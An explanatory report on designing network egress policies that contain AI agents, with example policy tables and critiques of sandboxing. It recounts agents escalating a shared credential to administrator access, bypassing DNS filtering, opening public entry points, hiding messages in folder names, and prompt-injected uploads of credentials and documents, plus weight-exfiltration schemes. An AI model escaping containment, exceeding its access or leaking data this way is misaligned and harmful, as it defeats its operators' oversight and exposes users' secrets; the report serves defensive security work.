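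Juniper's *Reverse Shell Overview* describes a firewall that briefly examines the traffic between two machines and then, without waiting for a person, permits or blocks a session that resembles a reverse shell. Automatic blocking suits alerts that are rarely wrong. If the detector in the earlier example blocked sessions automatically, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones a day. Pausing an agent is usually less disruptive than disconnecting a person, since the agent can resume after a review, but the pause must also cover any processes the agent started.

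Elastic's *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence* recommends changing all credentials and access tokens associated with a compromised system, then watching for renewed contact, because copied credentials can still work after the connection is closed. For an agent, that means changing every credential it could read, including those for accounts signed in on its browser, because the logs may not show which ones it sent. Responders should copy the logs and the sandbox's files before deleting anything, or they may lose the only record of what the agent could reach.

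Short-lived credentials reduce this work. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a design that gives an agent a token for one subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. A stolen token would then stop working even if nobody noticed the theft.

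## What an egress policy for agents should restrict

A persistent channel needs a way to send data to an outsider, a way to get data back, something inside that acts on the returned data, and a link that continues without fresh permission. An egress policy should remove at least one of these from every route an agent has. Podala Narasimha proposes testing whether each rule would still hold if an attacker fully controlled the agent. A proxy that the agent cannot alter passes this test, but a warning in the system prompt does not.

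SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems, already contains much of such a policy. Its boundary protection control, SC-7, requires systems to connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces. This wording appears in *system and communications protection* from FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services.

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cyber security guidance from these countries specifically on agentic AI. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as network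 egress.

Nobody can approve every connection. Li and colleagues recorded an average of 89 flows per agent run, so 100 runs a day would require 8,900 decisions. Claude Code's users also paid less attention to each permission prompt as they saw more of them, and approved roughly 93 per cent, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

Human approval is more useful for exceptions than for routine traffic, which a fixed list can handle. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls for a new decision each time an agent needs a connection that its sandbox would otherwise block. It rejects "allow-once / run-many", in which one approval covers every later connection. This is sensible, because a channel approved once could then be reopened without another decision.

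### Destinations

Under NIST control SC-7(5), as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, organisations should deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. NIST's explanation in an earlier edition, available in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, applies the rule to both inbound and outbound traffic. This prevents an agent from sending traffic to an outsider who has no account or foothold on an allowed host.

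An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the rule should not depend on where an instruction came from. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the prompt. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this case, such as egress controls that block the upload regardless of intent.

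Allowlists tend to grow because people add hosts to solve immediate problems and have no immediate reason to remove them. Under a related NIST control, SC-7(4), organisations record why they need each exception and for how long, then review the exceptions and remove any they no longer need, according to STIG Viewer. An entry for an agent could also name the tool and the task that use the host. Reviewing entries this way would probably have caught the expired domain in the ForcedLeak attack.

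Turning the network off by default makes ordinary downloads fail from the first day. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that this setting prevents Codex from fetching the software a project depends on, as well as from uploading stolen data.

### The reach of permitted services

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an agent that can take over a service on its allowlist can reach whatever that service can. In July 2026, OpenAI's package store had the internet access that its containers lacked. The operator therefore has to find out what each listed service can contact and what it will do at a caller's request.

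GitLab recommends blocking the parts of a service that the agent never uses. An agent that installs packages has to download files, but it has no reason to call the package store's administrative functions or renew an access token there. The store should be able to contact only the registries it serves. GitLab also advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet, which means patching an internal package store as urgently as a public website.

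A web cache that fetches pages on request should refuse write requests and strip credentials from the requests it forwards. In May 2026, agents with internet access through OpenAI's web cache used other people's exposed tokens to send write requests to Hugging Face, and one agent set up a small web proxy there. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion.

Since July, OpenAI has been limiting outbound access from its research systems to approved destinations. The restrictions also cover indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, and may use only a cached service that particular workflows need. Other research can fetch live pages through that service in cases OpenAI approves. Two separate layers enforce the limits, one at the sandbox and one across the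 wider cluster, so that a failure in either should not open the network.

The exception for cached pages needs a precise definition. If the service collects pages before the run, an agent's request stops at the cache. If the service fetches pages when an agent asks for them, the page's owner can see the request, and the cache becomes a transitive route. OpenAI's plan addressed the right weakness, but the company said in August that parts of it were still under way, and in September an agent got past DNS filtering during training. Either the new limits did not yet apply to that run or they did not cover name lookups well enough.

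### Services where anyone can post

A service that carries material from strangers can let an attacker both send data to an agent and receive data from it, so the policy should be narrower than a list of permitted host names. Anthropic learned this from a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which has to contact Anthropic's own service. A malicious file caused Claude to upload a user's documents to that service with an attacker's key, and the filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic's fix is a proxy that accepts only the token issued to that session. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the host offers.

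The policy should name the account, repository or folder that an agent may use, and let the agent write only where outsiders cannot read. Internal systems need the same check. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with software and machine credentials, points out that an agent can leak secrets into build logs or support tickets that another system later copies outside.

Blocking file uploads may not be enough to stop agents from posting messages. After OpenAI restricted requests to its package store in early July, agents put messages in the names of folders. The policy should therefore deny every action that creates something another agent can read, including a folder or a log entry. Agents lose a convenient shared workspace this way, but those that have to cooperate can use a messaging tool that the operator provides and monitors.

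### Protocols, methods and proxies

If an agent can reach only a web proxy, it cannot hold open a raw TCP connection or start an encrypted login session to another machine. This removes the simplest persistent channels, although the agent can still poll through the proxy. NIST control SC-7(8) covers this arrangement by routing traffic through authenticated proxy servers. Control SC-7(7) restricts split tunnelling, in which a remote laptop sends some traffic through the organisation's network and the rest directly to the internet. Split tunnelling could let an agent on the laptop bypass the organisation's proxy.

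Limits on HTTP methods reduce uploads but don't prevent every leak, and they also block some legitimate traffic. Git, for example, normally uses POST to download code over HTTP as well as to upload it. A rule for a code host should therefore specify paths and repositories instead of refusing every POST.

### Byte limits

A limit on outgoing data removes none of the four conditions. It makes large thefts slow and does almost nothing about small ones. At 1 MB a second, a terabyte takes a million seconds:

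1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The sizes below are round figures for illustration.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 MB a second | At 1 kB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written command | 200 bytes | 0.0002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| A private key | 3 kB | 0.003 seconds | 3 seconds |
| A code project | 100 MB | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| A customer database | 50 GB | 14 hours | 19 months |
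| The weights of a large model | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 32 years |

Even a limit a thousand times stricter lets a key out within seconds. Daily limits have the same weakness. At 10 MB a day, stealing a terabyte would take 274 years, but more than 3,000 keys could still get out every day.

The limit on outbound data also has to apply to all the agents together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of a model. At 1 MB per second each, the servers would leak a terabyte in 100 seconds.

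Rinberg and colleagues studied model weights hidden in a model's ordinary replies. They estimate that their detection method would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days. That gives people time to respond, and a model stolen slowly enough may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. Slowing the theft does not protect a password in the same way, because a password is short enough to steal all at once.

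Byte limits still suit an operator who holds something large and valuable. They need a separate, larger allowance for calls to the model provider.

### Name lookup

The policy should leave name lookups to the egress proxy and deny the sandbox access to public resolvers, which closes the two-way path through DNS. A few programs that must look up addresses themselves will fail. This disrupts less than most other restrictions do, and the September incident at OpenAI is a strong reason to accept it.

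### Connection lifetime and the end of a session

NIST's control SC-10, "Network Disconnect", ends a connection when the session ends or after a set period of inactivity. The inactivity limit does little against a program that sends keep-alives. Ending connections when the session ends is more useful, provided the operator also revokes the session's identity at the proxy. The proxy will then refuse the next poll from any program still running, unless it is given new permission.

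Sessions also need a maximum length, or an agent that never finishes will keep its access indefinitely. Long jobs will sometimes hit the limit, and somebody will have to renew the session.

### Background and scheduled processes

When a task ends, the operator should stop every process the agent started and delete the sandbox. Scheduled tasks should require a person's approval and have an expiry date. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, partly so that material from one user's session cannot affect another's. The agent must then reinstall its software every session, unless the operator prepares a clean copy.

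Deleting the sandbox does not help if the agent has changed a file that runs outside it. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a locally installed formatting tool, which the user's code editor then runs outside the sandbox when the user saves a file. NVIDIA recommends putting the editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox.

Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's settings run commands before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user has answered.

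### Credentials

The policy should keep credentials outside the sandbox and have the proxy add them to approved requests. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's protected store and gives its virtual machine a limited token for one session. An administrator can revoke that token without affecting the user's access.

Each agent should have its own identity. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package store, and agents used a flaw in the store to turn that credential into administrator access. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new workloads. Separate credentials also let operators tell which agent made a request.

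NHIMG cites a survey in which organisations took an estimated 27 days on average to deal with a leaked secret. Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked secret remains usable, but someone must connect each service to the system that issues these credentials, and older software may accept only a permanent key.

### Tools that expose a port or open a tunnel

A tunnel needs an outside endpoint, so a strict list of allowed destinations already blocks most tunnels. The policy should also prevent agents from changing the network. An agent with broad rights in a cloud account can create a public entry point without any tunnelling program, as agents at OpenAI did on 19 July. Removing network administration rights from the agent's cloud account prevents this.

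Developers lose an easy way to show colleagues a website that an agent is building. A preview through the company's own gateway that requires a sign-in serves the same purpose. Companies need to decide separately whether to allow remote control features in agent products, because a destination list may not block them.

### Who may change the policy

An agent that can edit its own policy can give itself permission to bypass every other restriction. OpenAI now has controls intended to stop workloads and compromised services from modifying their own network boundaries. NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from writing to any configuration file, wherever it is stored.

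*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, a vendor of development environments, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for rating such controls. A setting that the agent can ignore scores 1. A software control scores 2 if the agent cannot bypass it but an operator can reconfigure it. Limits in the operating system's kernel score 3 if nobody can undo them once they take effect. Most egress proxies would score 2, so the choice of operator matters.

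The person who wants the task finished is a poor judge of whether to loosen the egress rules. Someone else should approve changes, and temporary changes should expire automatically. The agent's owner will sometimes have to wait for a decision.

### Three example policies

The policies below are examples, and their numbers are starting points to adjust. The first is for a coding agent that works on a company's private software. The second is for a research agent that has to read pages nobody can list in advance. The third is for a run that trains or tests a model capable of finding security flaws.

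| Restriction | Coding agent | Research agent | High-risk run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Model provider, company code host, company package mirror | Public web pages through a fetch service; no private addresses | Named services inside the run's own network |
| Reach of those services | Mirror contacts only chosen registries | Fetch service has no route to internal systems | No internet access, direct or indirect |
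| Posting | Private repositories attached to the task | None | None, including in stores that other agents can read |
| Protocols and methods | HTTPS; uploads to one branch of the project | HTTPS; GET only, with no forms or sign-ins | Only the requests the task needs |
| Name lookup | By the proxy | By the fetch service | Internal names only |
| Outgoing data | 50 MB a task, apart from model calls | 200 pages a task | Results only, by a separate route |
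| Lifetime | Ends with the task; 8 hours at most | Ends with the task; 1 hour at most | Ends with each attempt |
| Background and scheduled work | None after the task; schedules need approval | None; the agent has no shell | None; a new sandbox for each attempt |
| Credentials | Added by the proxy for one task | None | One for each sandbox, with no use elsewhere |
| Ports and tunnels | None; previews through the company gateway | None | None; any attempt raises an alert |
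| Policy changes | Security team; exceptions expire | Security team | Two people, neither running the experiment |

The coding agent can still receive hostile text in a package or a bug report, and may act on it. The policy prevents the sender from seeing the results or replying. Its weakest points are the mirror and the code host, so the company owns both. If the agent needs public documentation, the operator can let it search a stored index.

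A research agent cannot have a short list of destinations, so its policy withholds sensitive data instead. The agent gets no confidential files or accounts, and its user should not put secrets in the question. This removes one of Willison's three preconditions for a leak. Podala Narasimha cites these preconditions and Meta's version of them, the "Agents Rule of Two", and concludes that removing any one of the three sharply limits the harm.

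The fetch service can reduce the remaining leak by accepting only addresses from the user, the search results or pages already fetched. The model then cannot compose an address that contains data. It can still leak a little by choosing among the links on a page, but the cap on pages limits how much. If each page offered 1,024 links, one choice would carry 10 bits, and 200 choices would carry 250 bytes, which could be enough for a password but not for a document.

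A hostile page can still mislead the research agent, so a system with access to confidential data should treat the agent's report as untrusted text. Anthropic warns about agents that trust another agent's output more than raw web content. That trust would let the page's instructions influence the system with confidential data, even though it is separate from the research agent.

Under the high-risk policy, the operator assumes that the agent will look for flaws in anything it can reach. The operator prepares packages and reference pages before the run and keeps the program that calls the model outside the sandbox. Someone also has to be able to stop the run quickly. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also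 working on stopping runs automatically when nobody answers.

### No network or a filtered one

Some critics would give agents no package service. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the caching proxy in OpenAI's sandbox was "entirely unnecessary". He would have the agent ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to place the package in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests commonly use a hardware data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.

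Keirstead is right that a read-only folder has far less to attack than a package store with user accounts and internet access. But his proposal takes a lot of human time when many agents need packages that nobody predicted. If 10,000 agents each made five requests and a person spent a minute on each request, the work would take 833 hours. Giving the job to a second agent saves that time, but the second agent then reads text from an agent the operator does not trust. Test results also have to get out, so a diode that only lets data in needs a separate exit.

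OpenAI used the filtered network because some workloads needed browsing or packages. Much research needs them, but not every run does. If the operator can prepare the material in advance, having no network is better because there is no filter to misconfigure. A filtered network makes sense when the task depends on outside material that changes or that nobody can predict.

### Destination lists or authorisation for each task

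Another criticism of destination lists is that they restrict where an agent can connect but not what it can do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses a gym reservation agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Every request went to an approved address. CoSAI wants permissions to tie each action to the person it serves and the record it affects, and to narrow whenever one agent passes work to another.

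NHIMG goes further, calling egress policy a last-line constraint and treating authorisation for each task as the main safeguard. It argues that an agent can combine permitted steps, such as reading a repository and installing a package, into a theft. Anthropic's experience with its own service supports the general point, since the traffic went to the correct destination but used the wrong account.

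Authorisation has a weakness too, because the system has to decide what the task permits. In the phishing exercise, the request came from a real user with a right to the files, so a check on that user's authority might have approved reading them. A destination list would have stopped the upload without judging anyone's purpose.

Against an outside controller, the list of permitted hosts should therefore take priority over authorisation. Authorisation matters most for hosts that the list has to permit and for actions that stay inside the network. Podala Narasimha combines the two by giving tools a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so that the agent cannot do more than the user is allowed to do. The paper includes no measurement of how well this works.

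### Whether sandboxing can suffice

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He presents himself as a referee of other people's arguments and reviews the OpenAI incidents alongside similar ones at Anthropic and Google. He criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package store in July without fixing a weeks-old flaw in the machine's Linux kernel.

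In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that personal agents would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, if they left instructions for each other in email or shared documents, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store. Isolation alone does not address this, because each agent could stay inside its own sandbox. The restriction on posting therefore has to cover the places where agents read each other's work.

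Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits with GPT 5.6-Cyber. The company concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the machine has too many features to attack, including those added by a virtual display.

The chief executive of Coder draws a different lesson from the July incident. In his TechRadar article, he blames poor construction and argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's experience partly supports it. Anthropic found that the established isolation software it used was dependable, while the proxy it had written itself let data out.

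The July incident gives some support to each side. The virtual machine around the agent's sandbox failed, but the outbound controls beyond it still blocked a direct connection. The agent got out only through a permitted service. So a sandbox can be worth having even if a capable agent may break it, provided the network limits do not depend on the sandbox and the permitted services do not offer an easier way out.

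Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. Security software on the user's computer could not inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs from it afterwards, but Anthropic says this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What strict lists cost in useful work

People often complain that strict lists make agents useless. Few published figures isolate this effect, and the available ones come from coding. In the benchmark tests by Liu and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, the lack of internet access affected about 2 per cent of problems. Everyday work probably suffers more, since benchmark problems come with most of their software prepared. A short list would defeat the purpose of a research agent.

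A firm boundary can also reduce how often an agent interrupts its user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox, which denies network access by default, reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent because the agent could act freely within it. The figure reflects file restrictions as well as network restrictions, and it does not measure how many tasks the agent finished.

An operator can estimate how much disruption a new policy would cause by running it in log-only mode and counting the tasks that would have failed. Suppose a company runs 200 tasks a day, 2 per cent of them need a host the policy blocks, and each exception takes 15 minutes to review. The company would then review four exceptions a day, which takes an hour. If 20 per cent of tasks needed exceptions, the reviews would take ten hours a day, and staff would have a strong incentive to switch the policy off.

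Lists that are too strict can also make agents behave worse. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more often when expected tools or internet access were missing. A refusal should therefore include the reason the request failed and how to ask for an exception, and the agent should be able to report that it cannot finish the task.
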